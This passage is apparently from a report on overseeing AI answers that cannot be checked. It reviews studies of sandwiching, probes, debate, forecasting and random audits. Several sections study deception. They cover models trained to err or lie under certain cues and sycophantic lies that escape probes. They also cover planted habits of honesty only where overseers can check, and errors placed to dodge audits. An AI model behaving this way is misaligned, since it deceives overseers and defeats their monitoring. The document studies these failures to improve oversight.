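Accurate confidence helps only if it changes what people believe. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones after seeing a model's explanation. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It also gives equal weight to cases that readers judge correctly without the explanation and cases that they misjudge without it. A reader who guesses scores 0.5.

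In one experiment, researchers ranked a model's responses by confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. Three language models acted as the readers. The score usually rose by less than 0.02. In most settings, the best policy was to hedge either every response or none, so the confidence figures were of little use in identifying which responses needed a warning.

Adding information worked better. On factual questions, the score rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked the individual claims in an explanation and marked the doubtful ones. This required a checker with more knowledge than the original model, and an overseer may not have one.

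Zhu and colleagues also recruited 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, or about 150 judgments per condition, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The students had passed a mathematics test and could often work out for themselves whether an answer was right. The head of the laboratory cannot do that with the 40-page proof, and depends much more on how the explanation reads.

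Training that makes explanations more appealing may do the most harm to overseers who cannot check the answers themselves. Zhu and colleagues followed the model Tulu 3.1 through its training and looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that had fooled language-model readers who saw no explanation. When the readers also saw the explanation, they caught 72% of these errors before the model underwent preference optimisation and 60% afterwards.

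## Experiments that hide the answers from the overseer

Researchers can use a question with a known answer in place of an uncheckable one if they hide the answer from whoever supervises the model. For example, the head of the laboratory could measure 500 melting points, withhold the results from her staff, and ask them to decide which of the assistant's answers to trust. She would then score their decisions against her measurements. In a well-known version of this design, called *sandwiching*, people who know less than the model supervise it and experts who know more than the model grade the outcome.

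The experiments differ in what the overseer may use instead of the answers, such as easier solved problems, the model's internal state, a weaker model's labels or a second model's criticism.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They defined hardness in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. In one test, for example, the easy questions were at high-school level and the hard ones at college level. Their measure of success is

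(easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or nothing. Easy training usually recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard training. It could even work better than hard training when the labels for hard questions contained more mistakes.

A model can have a high ratio and still answer many questions wrong. If it gets 50% of hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the ratio is 80%, but the model trained on easy questions gets 42% of the hard questions wrong.

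Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however difficult the question. They also saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the questions are much harder than the examples. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined this gap in more detail in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had done on them, sorted each benchmark into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and across large gaps it sometimes left models worse than no training.

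The two results conflict less than they appear to, because people and models find different questions hard. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models. A training set that is easy for people may therefore already contain many questions that are hard for models, which could explain part of the earlier success. The laboratory's ability to check answers depends mostly on what people find hard, so the design of Hase and colleagues is closer to its situation. But the assistant will make most of its mistakes on unchecked questions that are also hard for it, and Kordi and colleagues' results give little reason to expect success on those.

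Reinforcement learning also seems to carry over poorly when the model has to discover a new skill. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on 256 easy and 256 hard problems together. The model learned faster at first but ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than a model trained on the hard ones alone. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier levels failed to generalise to harder ones.

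An overseer may need only a way to tell which of the assistant's solutions to harder problems are right. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators (reward models) on the three easiest levels of a five-level mathematics benchmark. They used the evaluators to choose among a model's solutions to problems from all five levels. When an evaluator chose among 1,024 solutions to each problem, a model with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% of the problems right. Without an evaluator, a majority vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for a model of that size trained on easy problems.

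The evaluator only has to score right solutions above wrong ones, so its success is evidence that it can rank solutions, not that it is calibrated. The closest result on calibration is from Damani and colleagues, whose model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on its training task and 0.19 on harder mathematics.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Sometimes the overseer can label the hard questions but makes mistakes. Burns and colleagues simulated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models consistently did better than the weaker models, so they were not simply copying the errors in the labels.

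Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound both the student's error and its calibration. Let d be the average divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times √d. A student that imitates its teacher closely therefore cannot be much better than the teacher. For yes-or-no questions, their second theorem is equivalent to

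|ECE of student − ECE of teacher| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)).

If the teacher's ECE is 0.05 and d is 0.01, the student's should be at most 0.15.

However, the second theorem as stated does not hold for every pair of models. It is contradicted by Gopalan and Hu's example, in which a tiny change in forecasts causes a large change in the ECE. If the teacher makes the original forecasts and the student makes the changed ones, the divergence is about 0.000002. The theorem then implies that their ECEs differ by at most 0.0014, but the teacher's is zero and the student's is 0.499. The inequality does hold if the ECE is replaced with the distance from calibration studied by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, which is the smallest average change that would make the probabilities perfectly calibrated.

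With that repair, the result is useful on uncheckable questions, because the overseer can estimate d from the two models' outputs without knowing the correct answers. She still needs to know how well calibrated the teacher is on those questions. If the laboratory's staff act as the teacher and are 70% confident in tangled arguments that are right 40% of the time, a student that imitates them closely will also be about 30 points too confident.

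Yao and colleagues also trained small models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, to pick the less harmful of two replies. Better teachers produced more accurate students. But larger students tended to have a higher ECE, and as the teachers grew, the students' ECE first fell and then rose. Choosing the teacher and student by accuracy alone could therefore make calibration worse.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

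A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. If a model represents the truth internally but says something else, a probe might recover the truth.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. For example, when an addition problem includes Bob's name, the models accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can verify only easy, honest answers.

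The best type of probe had an AUROC of 0.79 at telling true statements from false ones. Probes trained on Bob's own errors scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers from Alice scored 0.87 on her hard questions. On average, the best type of probe recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores, but the share ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in. Probes of the later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to say instead of what was true.

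Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the usual pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without training on any of Bob's errors. A laboratory could use such a detector to notice when the assistant is working in an unfamiliar way, but not to find the right answer.

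Later experiments show that a probe can score perfectly on checked cases and then fail badly on others. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so no one can tell from the training data which of the two a probe has learned to read. When Jayabahu trained probes only on conversations with allies and tested them on a model that always lied to rivals, their average AUROC with rivals was 0.006, meaning they ranked the true values almost exactly backwards. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained the same way scored 0.815 and 0.969.

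Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the information was still there. But their training set was also about twice as large and included conversations in which the model lied and the researcher knew the truth. An overseer cannot get such examples for questions she cannot check. The game is also easy in one respect, because the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

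Jayabahu found an experimental counterpart to the direct translator and the human simulator, which give the same answers wherever people can check. Two probes of another model were right on every ally test, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

A probe can fail even when no one has trained the model to lie. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards, but in layers four to ten they got negated versions of those facts almost entirely backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but an overseer who tested only plain statements would have had no reason to prefer those layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that existing probes missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes carried over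 better between sycophancy and other kinds of truth in base models than in chat models, so the training that turns a base model into a chat model may make this failure worse.

### Labels that agree with one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no correct answers in training at all. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. It scores each set by

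α × (how well the model predicts each label from the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Calling two different answers to one sum both true counts as a contradiction. The model then learns from the labels with the best score the search could find.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% |
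| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Of these tasks, the blog task is the closest to one that overseers really cannot check, since human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. The researchers could still score the model because the bloggers had stated their own gender. On a fourth task, judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the model reached 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with labels from crowdworkers.

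Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet in this way. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another AI model scored both assistants, so this comparison is weaker evidence of correctness than the tests with known answers.

The method fails when the labels the overseer wants do not follow a concept that comes naturally to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the method did no better than chance at predicting that reader's choices. Popular beliefs about coatings also form a coherent set of labels, so the search may settle on them instead of the truth if popular belief is the more prominent concept for the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed when the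 pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that produced the data. The laboratory cannot verify that this condition holds for its unchecked questions.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests with such distractions. They tried a range of methods, some using no labels and some trained on easy tasks. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the speaker's political side more closely than they matched the facts.

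Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores on the mathematics and neutral scores on the politics. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, which would be about 50% if the scores were equally confident on both. No method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematical answers well (AUROC above 0.8). An overseer who used one of these methods to choose among the three battery projects could get a confident answer even if no project is objectively best.

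Long projects pose a further problem. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* points out that short questions have obvious variants that an answer must agree with. For advice on designing an experiment, the model would have to find the relevant questions itself, and nobody knows whether agreement on any fixed number of them is enough.

### A critic for a weaker judge

The theorems about debate do not show whether debate helps the judges that developers actually have. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simple version in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with language models as judges. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic that was free to agree or disagree commented on it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers knew the right verdicts because the tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120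 visual logic puzzles, each with a single correct grid.

They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
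|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gains of 14 points or more are statistically significant, and the other two results are not. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

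Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the first pairing, the judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the solution, 0.69 with consultancy, 0.85 with the solution and the critic's opening, and 0.83 with a full debate. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself, the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pairing. In a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Testing the first condition also requires known answers, so the laboratory could compare a critic with its staff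 on melting points but not on ten-year weathering.

The judges gave only a verdict of correct or incorrect, not a probability, so the gains provide no evidence about calibration. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can also help with scientific proposals, for example by exposing a hidden assumption, but they have not tested this.

### When the model can tell the difference

These experiments all hide the answers from the overseer, but they do not make the questions look uncheckable to the model. A difficult mathematics problem from a benchmark still looks like something that somebody can mark. If a model behaves the same whether or not the overseer has the answer key, that may only be because it could not detect the difference or had no incentive to act on it.

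In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) labeled identical science questions A or B and taught a small model two habits in equal measure. One was to answer questions marked A correctly and refuse those marked B, and the other was the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions marked A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions marked B fell from 40% to zero.

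The researchers saw the same pattern when the unhelpful habit was to give the letter after the correct one, such as D instead of C. An overseer would notice refusals, but one without the answers could not easily tell that these replies were wrong.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealised model in which training changes only how often each habit appears. Habits that earn less than the maximum reward die out. If two habits both earn the maximum, training increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. Suppose an assistant starts with three habits: being honest everywhere (30%), being honest only where staff can check (50%), and guessing (20%). Both honest habits earn full reward on checked questions, so training eliminates guessing and raises the ratio of the second habit to the first above its initial 1.67.

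The experiment shows that a model can improve on every checked question while getting worse on the same questions elsewhere. It does not show that ordinary training produces these habits, because the researchers planted them. The label was also much plainer than any natural clue. But Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use, so the clues such a habit would need may already be available.

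### Harder tests

Hidden-answer experiments can still provide strong evidence against a method. If a method fails when the researchers know the answers, an overseer has little reason to rely on it when nobody knows them. This makes Canavan and colleagues' distractions and Jayabahu's game useful, even though both are artificial.

How much passing a test should count in a method's favor depends on how often defective methods also pass. Suppose the head of the laboratory gives a method a 50% chance of working on her unchecked questions. If working methods pass the test 95% of the time and defective ones pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises her estimate only to 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. If defective methods passed only 20% of the time, a pass would raise it to 83%.

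A test that hard would need answers from a source the overseer could not use, such as the bloggers who stated their own gender. It should contain questions on which popular belief is wrong, questions with no answer, and rare errors. Canavan and colleagues showed that rare errors matter. They trained methods on sequences of computer commands, at least 99% of which were safe, and none of these methods distinguished safe from malicious sequences with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on an easy task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

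Some of the models should also behave differently when they detect, from clues subtler than a name or a letter, that nobody can check them. One team could build these models, and another could try to find the right answers without knowing which models were altered. AISI describes an earlier contest like this, in which researchers tried to detect misalignment that others had planted in a model, and suggests repeating it with reward models.

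The second team would also have to fix every choice before seeing the answers. Even careful experiments sometimes break this rule. Some methods that use no labels can separate statements into two groups but cannot tell which group is true, and Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction scored better. An overseer without the answers would have to guess, and a wrong guess would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

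Finally, the team should submit a probability for each answer, so that researchers can measure calibration at each confidence level and separately for each kind of question. Few of the experiments above did this. A method with an AUROC of 0.79 may be good enough for choosing which answers specialists examine first, but the head of the laboratory cannot decide from the AUROC whether to accept an answer submitted with a probability of 90%.

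## Evidence from answers that came later or were bought by audit

Researchers who hide answers from an overseer can only use questions that somebody can already answer. The laboratory's position is closer to that of people who make predictions and learn the truth years later, or who pay to learn it for a small sample of cases.

### Fifteen years of deaths

Kim and colleagues tested universal adaptability, their theorem that one multiaccurate predictor can do about as well as reweighting on every new population, on two US household surveys. The source was 20,050 adults from the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, and the target was 19,738 adults from the National Health Interview Survey. The outcome was death within 15 years, taken from death certificates. They fitted the predictor to deaths in the source alone, using facts such as age, sex, income, smoking and health,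 and used deaths in the target only to score the estimates.

People aged 75 or over made up 13.7% of the source group and 6.8% of the target group. In the source group 27.7% died, compared with 17.6% in the target group, so using the source average as the estimate for the target would have given a figure 10.1 percentage points too high. The table gives the errors of the better methods in percentage points, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high.

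| Group | Died in target | Reweighting, one model | Reweighting, model for each group | Multicalibrated predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57% | +2.37 | – | +0.52 |
| Women | 16.48% | +2.40 | +3.99 | +0.90 |
| Ages 18–24 | 2.23% | 0.00 | −0.39 | +1.76 |
| Ages 25–44 | 3.86% | −0.20 | −0.41 | +0.66 |
| Ages 65–69 | 45.52% | −4.23 | −5.23 | −1.99 |
| White | 18.70% | +3.53 | +0.75 | +0.69 |
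| Hispanic | 10.18% | +1.73 | +0.48 | +1.55 |

The predictor came closer to the true death rate than the single reweighting model in nine of the study's twelve groups, and closer than the separate models in seven. It did worse than both for the two youngest groups. For people aged 18 to 24, it estimated a death rate of 4.0%, nearly double the true 2.2%. The multiaccuracy test can easily miss this error, because 1.76 points in 14% of the source counts as about 0.24 points. The correction still helped, since the same model estimated 8.3% without it.

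This was a favourable case for the theory. Which survey a person ended up in had little to do with how hard their death was to predict, so people of the same age, health and habits probably had about the same chance of dying whichever survey they were in. The laboratory cannot assume this holds for answers that its staff gave up on.

### Outcomes that exist only if a judge allows them

In bail decisions, the reason an answer is missing matters. A judge in the United States decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court later learns whether a released defendant failed to appear or committed a new crime, but it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this *The Selective Labels Problem*. It is difficult because judges see things in the courtroom that the data do not record.

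Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the 60 whose relatives came to court. Six of them, or 10%, fail to appear. If 16 of the other 40, or 40%, would also have failed to appear, the true rate for this record is 22%. A predictor trained on the released defendants gives all 100 a 10% risk of failing to appear, and it is perfectly calibrated on the 60 cases the court can score.

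The laboratory's checked long answers were right 70% of the time, and its unchecked ones 40%. This gap could arise in this way if staff check the answers that look tidy and nobody records which answers looked tidy.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If courts assign cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The researchers start with the people the most lenient judges released, have an algorithm hypothetically jail the riskiest of them until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the failure rate among those still released with that judge's. This uses only outcomes the court already has. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to New York City. Its simulations suggested that ranking defendants by predicted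 risk could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to about 42% without more crime. Some of the simulations had to assume how jailed defendants would have behaved, and the comparison of lenient and strict judges served as a check.

The head of the laboratory could use the method by assigning answers to her staff at random. Say one person checks 60 of every 100 answers and finds 48 right, while a more patient colleague checks 90 and finds 63 right. If the colleague checks everything the first person would have checked, then 15 of the 30 extra answers are right, or 50%, compared with 80% of the answers the first person checks. Neither of them checks the remaining 10, so the success rate for the whole batch could be anywhere from 63% to 73%.

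### Forecasts that later resolved

Questions about the future are a natural test for AI systems. Nobody knows the answer when the system gives its probability, and the answer becomes known later whether or not anyone could follow the system's reasoning.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting systems. The AI team scored 0.26 points per question less than the professionals, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. For the spring comparison, Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the contest, used 99 shared questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. All of them resolved within months.

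Scores like these depend on more than calibration, so nearly matching professionals does not by itself show that a model is well calibrated. Two studies measured calibration directly. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' averaged probabilities for football results roughly matched how often those results occurred, with deviations in several ranges. The models' separate ratings of their own confidence were useful for ranking forecasts, but not as calibrated probabilities. Accuracy rose from 49.8% in the least confident group to 73.1% in the most confident.

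*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) covers forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% of the trials were completed, but the models' average forecasts were somewhat too low, ranging from 66% to 71%. One model, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have scored by always giving the base rate. Rescaling its forecasts lowered the score to 0.148.

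Outcomes can also serve as training data. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on questions that had since resolved. On new questions, including 293 from Metaculus, it was better calibrated than a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not received this training.

Forecasting records can, however, overstate a model's skill. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn about temporal leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model, for instance through its training data, so that the model is partly remembering. Models may also copy other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding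 records in earlier contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such systems may be restating market prices, and points to a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, and GPT-4.5 is an old model. But the objection is important for the laboratory, because there is no market price on its coating for a model to copy.

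### Next month and the next decade

The head of the laboratory would like to treat a good record on this quarter's questions as a reason to trust a ten-year forecast. Evidence from crowds of people gives this some support. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts, with horizons from hours to years, and found that events happened about as often as the prices implied. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, so the good overall record did not extend to every group of questions.

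The evidence for language models is less encouraging. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast a range of percentiles for quantities in simulated games, such as the size of a treasury. More capable models were more accurate at the shortest horizon (rank correlation +0.67) but less accurate at the longest (−0.42). The same reversal appeared in 1,339 real series of measles cases from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation went from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Choosing a model by its two-week accuracy would therefore have tended to select a bad one for 20-week forecasts.

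This seems to happen because capable models detect accelerating growth and extend it too far, so the top of their range is much too high when the growth ends. One model forecasting Brazilian inflation wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but followed the trend anyway and gave a median about seven million times the eventual figure. When the researchers replaced accelerating growth with linear growth, more capable models again did better than less capable ones, even though the series still crashed.

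Yes-or-no scoring doesn't detect this failure. Suppose two models both give a 95% chance that cases will exceed 400, but one has a 90th percentile of 1,000 and the other has one of 100,000. If 500 cases occur, their Brier scores are identical. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the simulated games. The reversal is therefore a reason for caution about long-range forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster, and a weaker one for caution about an assistant's 80% confidence that a coating will last.

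Human forecasters offer a longer record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. So far 38 have resolved, and the next will resolve in 2030. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with views about catastrophic risks by 2100, so an overseer cannot find out which long-term view to believe by asking the most accurate short-term forecasters. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, since nobody knows yet who was right about 2100.

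In one part of the tournament, forecasting skill did not carry over to a new subject, AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while experts on the subject gave 24.6%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year at 5%. One surprise at 5% is weak evidence of miscalibration, but errors in the same direction year after year are a calibration failure on an easily identified group of questions, those about AI progress.

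### Buying answers at random

When cost is the only obstacle to checking, an overseer may be able to pay to have a few tasks checked instead of waiting for the answers to emerge. If she picks them at random from the tasks she would otherwise leave unchecked, she can estimate calibration on those tasks directly, without assuming that unchecked answers resemble checked ones.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of audits that is always enough. To estimate an error rate to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, she needs

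n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 audits (ln(40)/0.005) are enough to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, however large the batch. This bound is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives 385.

Much smaller audits are enough to settle some questions. By checking 50 randomly chosen answers, she can usually tell the good world, where 72% of the batch is right, from the bad one, where 45% is. If she concludes that she is in the good world when at least 30 of the 50 are right, and in the bad one otherwise, she will be correct about 98% of the time in either world.

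Ruling out rare failures takes many more audits. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failure in n audits is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 audits. So if she finds no failures in 3,000 audits, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. If she finds one failure, she needs about 4,700 audits to support the same claim. If each audit takes a specialist one day, 738 audits take about three working years and 3,000 take about twelve.

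She also needs more audits to measure calibration than to measure only the average success rate. Estimating the success rate at each of ten confidence levels to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence that all ten estimates are that accurate, takes about 1,200 audits per level, or 12,000 in total. She would need fewer if she sampled only from the answers she otherwise plans to accept without checking.

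Auditors must draw the random sample after the assistant has answered, so that an assistant able to place its errors strategically cannot know which answers will be checked. They must also finish every case they draw. If they abandon the hardest 10%, the selective labels problem returns, and the true error rate could be anywhere in a range ten percentage points wider than the formula gives.

### Letting the assistant's confidence reduce the bill

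Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few audits with a large number of unverified predictions. For the laboratory, the estimate of the success rate is

(average confidence over all unchecked answers) + (average of Y − p over the audited ones).

The second term corrects for the error in the confidence, as measured on the audited answers. Suppose the average confidence is 72% over 10,000 unchecked answers, and 180 of 400 audited answers are right. If the audited answers also had an average confidence of 72%, the correction is 45% − 72% = −27 points, and the estimated accuracy is 45%, give or take about five points.

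The method assumes that the audited answers are a random sample of the otherwise unchecked ones, or that the overseer knows how the sampling differed from random. It does not assume that the confidence figures are calibrated, because bad figures make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Good confidence estimates save money by reducing the number of audits needed. When confidence is calibrated and the batch is very large, using it multiplies that number by the Brier score divided by the variance of the outcomes. The laboratory's corrected predictor gives only 0.7 and 0.9, so even in the good world it saves about 2% of the audits. An assistant that correctly gave 95% to three quarters of its answers and 5% to the rest would save about three quarters of them. An overseer can therefore benefit from calibration if it has carried over, without having to trust that it has, though she still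 gets only an average for the batch.

### Labels that say less

Where a full answer is too expensive, partial information may be affordable. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* sends each multiple-choice question to a randomly chosen specialist who is responsible for one of the K options and says only whether that option is right. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let q be the share on which the AI system had avoided the rejected option. The system's accuracy is then

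A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 90%, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. At that accuracy, about 3.9 rejections give as much precision as one full answer.

The formula assumes that staff choose the specialist at random. Suppose they always choose the specialist for the most tempting wrong option, and the system picks that option whenever it is wrong. A system that is 70% accurate then has q = 70%, and the formula gives 10%. If staff always choose the specialist for an option the system would never pick, the formula gives 100%. The method also assumes that specialists are right about their own option and that exactly one option is correct, so it can't be used for open-ended advice.

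Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, go further and test and correct multicalibration without ordinary labels. In one of their settings, the overseer has a random sample of right answers, a random sample of all answers, and the overall share π that are right. She can then calculate the bias on any group from

E[c(X)(Y − p(X))] = π · E[c(X) | Y = 1] − E[c(X)p(X)].

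In the bad world, π is 45% and 80% of the right answers are long. For long answers the formula gives 0.45 × 0.80 − 0.90 × 0.70 = −0.27, which is the full overconfidence. If she believes that π is 72%, she gets −0.054 and misses four fifths of the overconfidence. The right answers she can collect most easily are also likely to be the easy ones, which are not a random sample.

Another of Futami and Ishida's settings needs only two unlabelled batches with known and different shares of right answers. Suppose 80% of one batch is right and 56% of it is long, while 40% of the other is right and 72% of it is long. Solving two equations with two unknowns then shows that 48% of right answers are long and 88% of wrong ones are. This assumes that right answers look alike in both batches, and that wrong answers do too. In their experiments, estimates from such weak labels can track those from full labels.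 But the laboratory would first have to know the share of right answers in each batch, which probably means auditing a random sample.

### Where no price buys the truth

The laboratory cannot pay to get the results of ten years of weathering sooner. It could ask the assistant about panels that staff put outside ten years ago and can inspect now, but the assistant may have read the results if they were published. Unpublished results avoid that problem, but they come from old paints, and the new compound may age differently.

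Other questions never get an answer. If the head of the laboratory picks one battery project, nobody will see how the other two would have gone under the same conditions. Alexander notes that such causal questions cannot be resolved in the real world, and that researchers are turning to strategy games, where they can reload a saved position and change one thing. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this with simulated worlds, which lets it score forecasts about interventions. Its questions are checkable only because the world is simulated, so applying the result to a battery project again requires assuming that calibration carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

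Even where an audit is possible, it misses any error that all the auditors share, such as a gap in the 40-page proof that every specialist would overlook.

Many batches will mix tasks an audit can settle with tasks it cannot. If 30% of the answers are beyond any audit and the rest are right 80% of the time, the success rate for the batch is between 56% and 86%. More audits make the 80% estimate more precise, but the 30-point gap stays the same.
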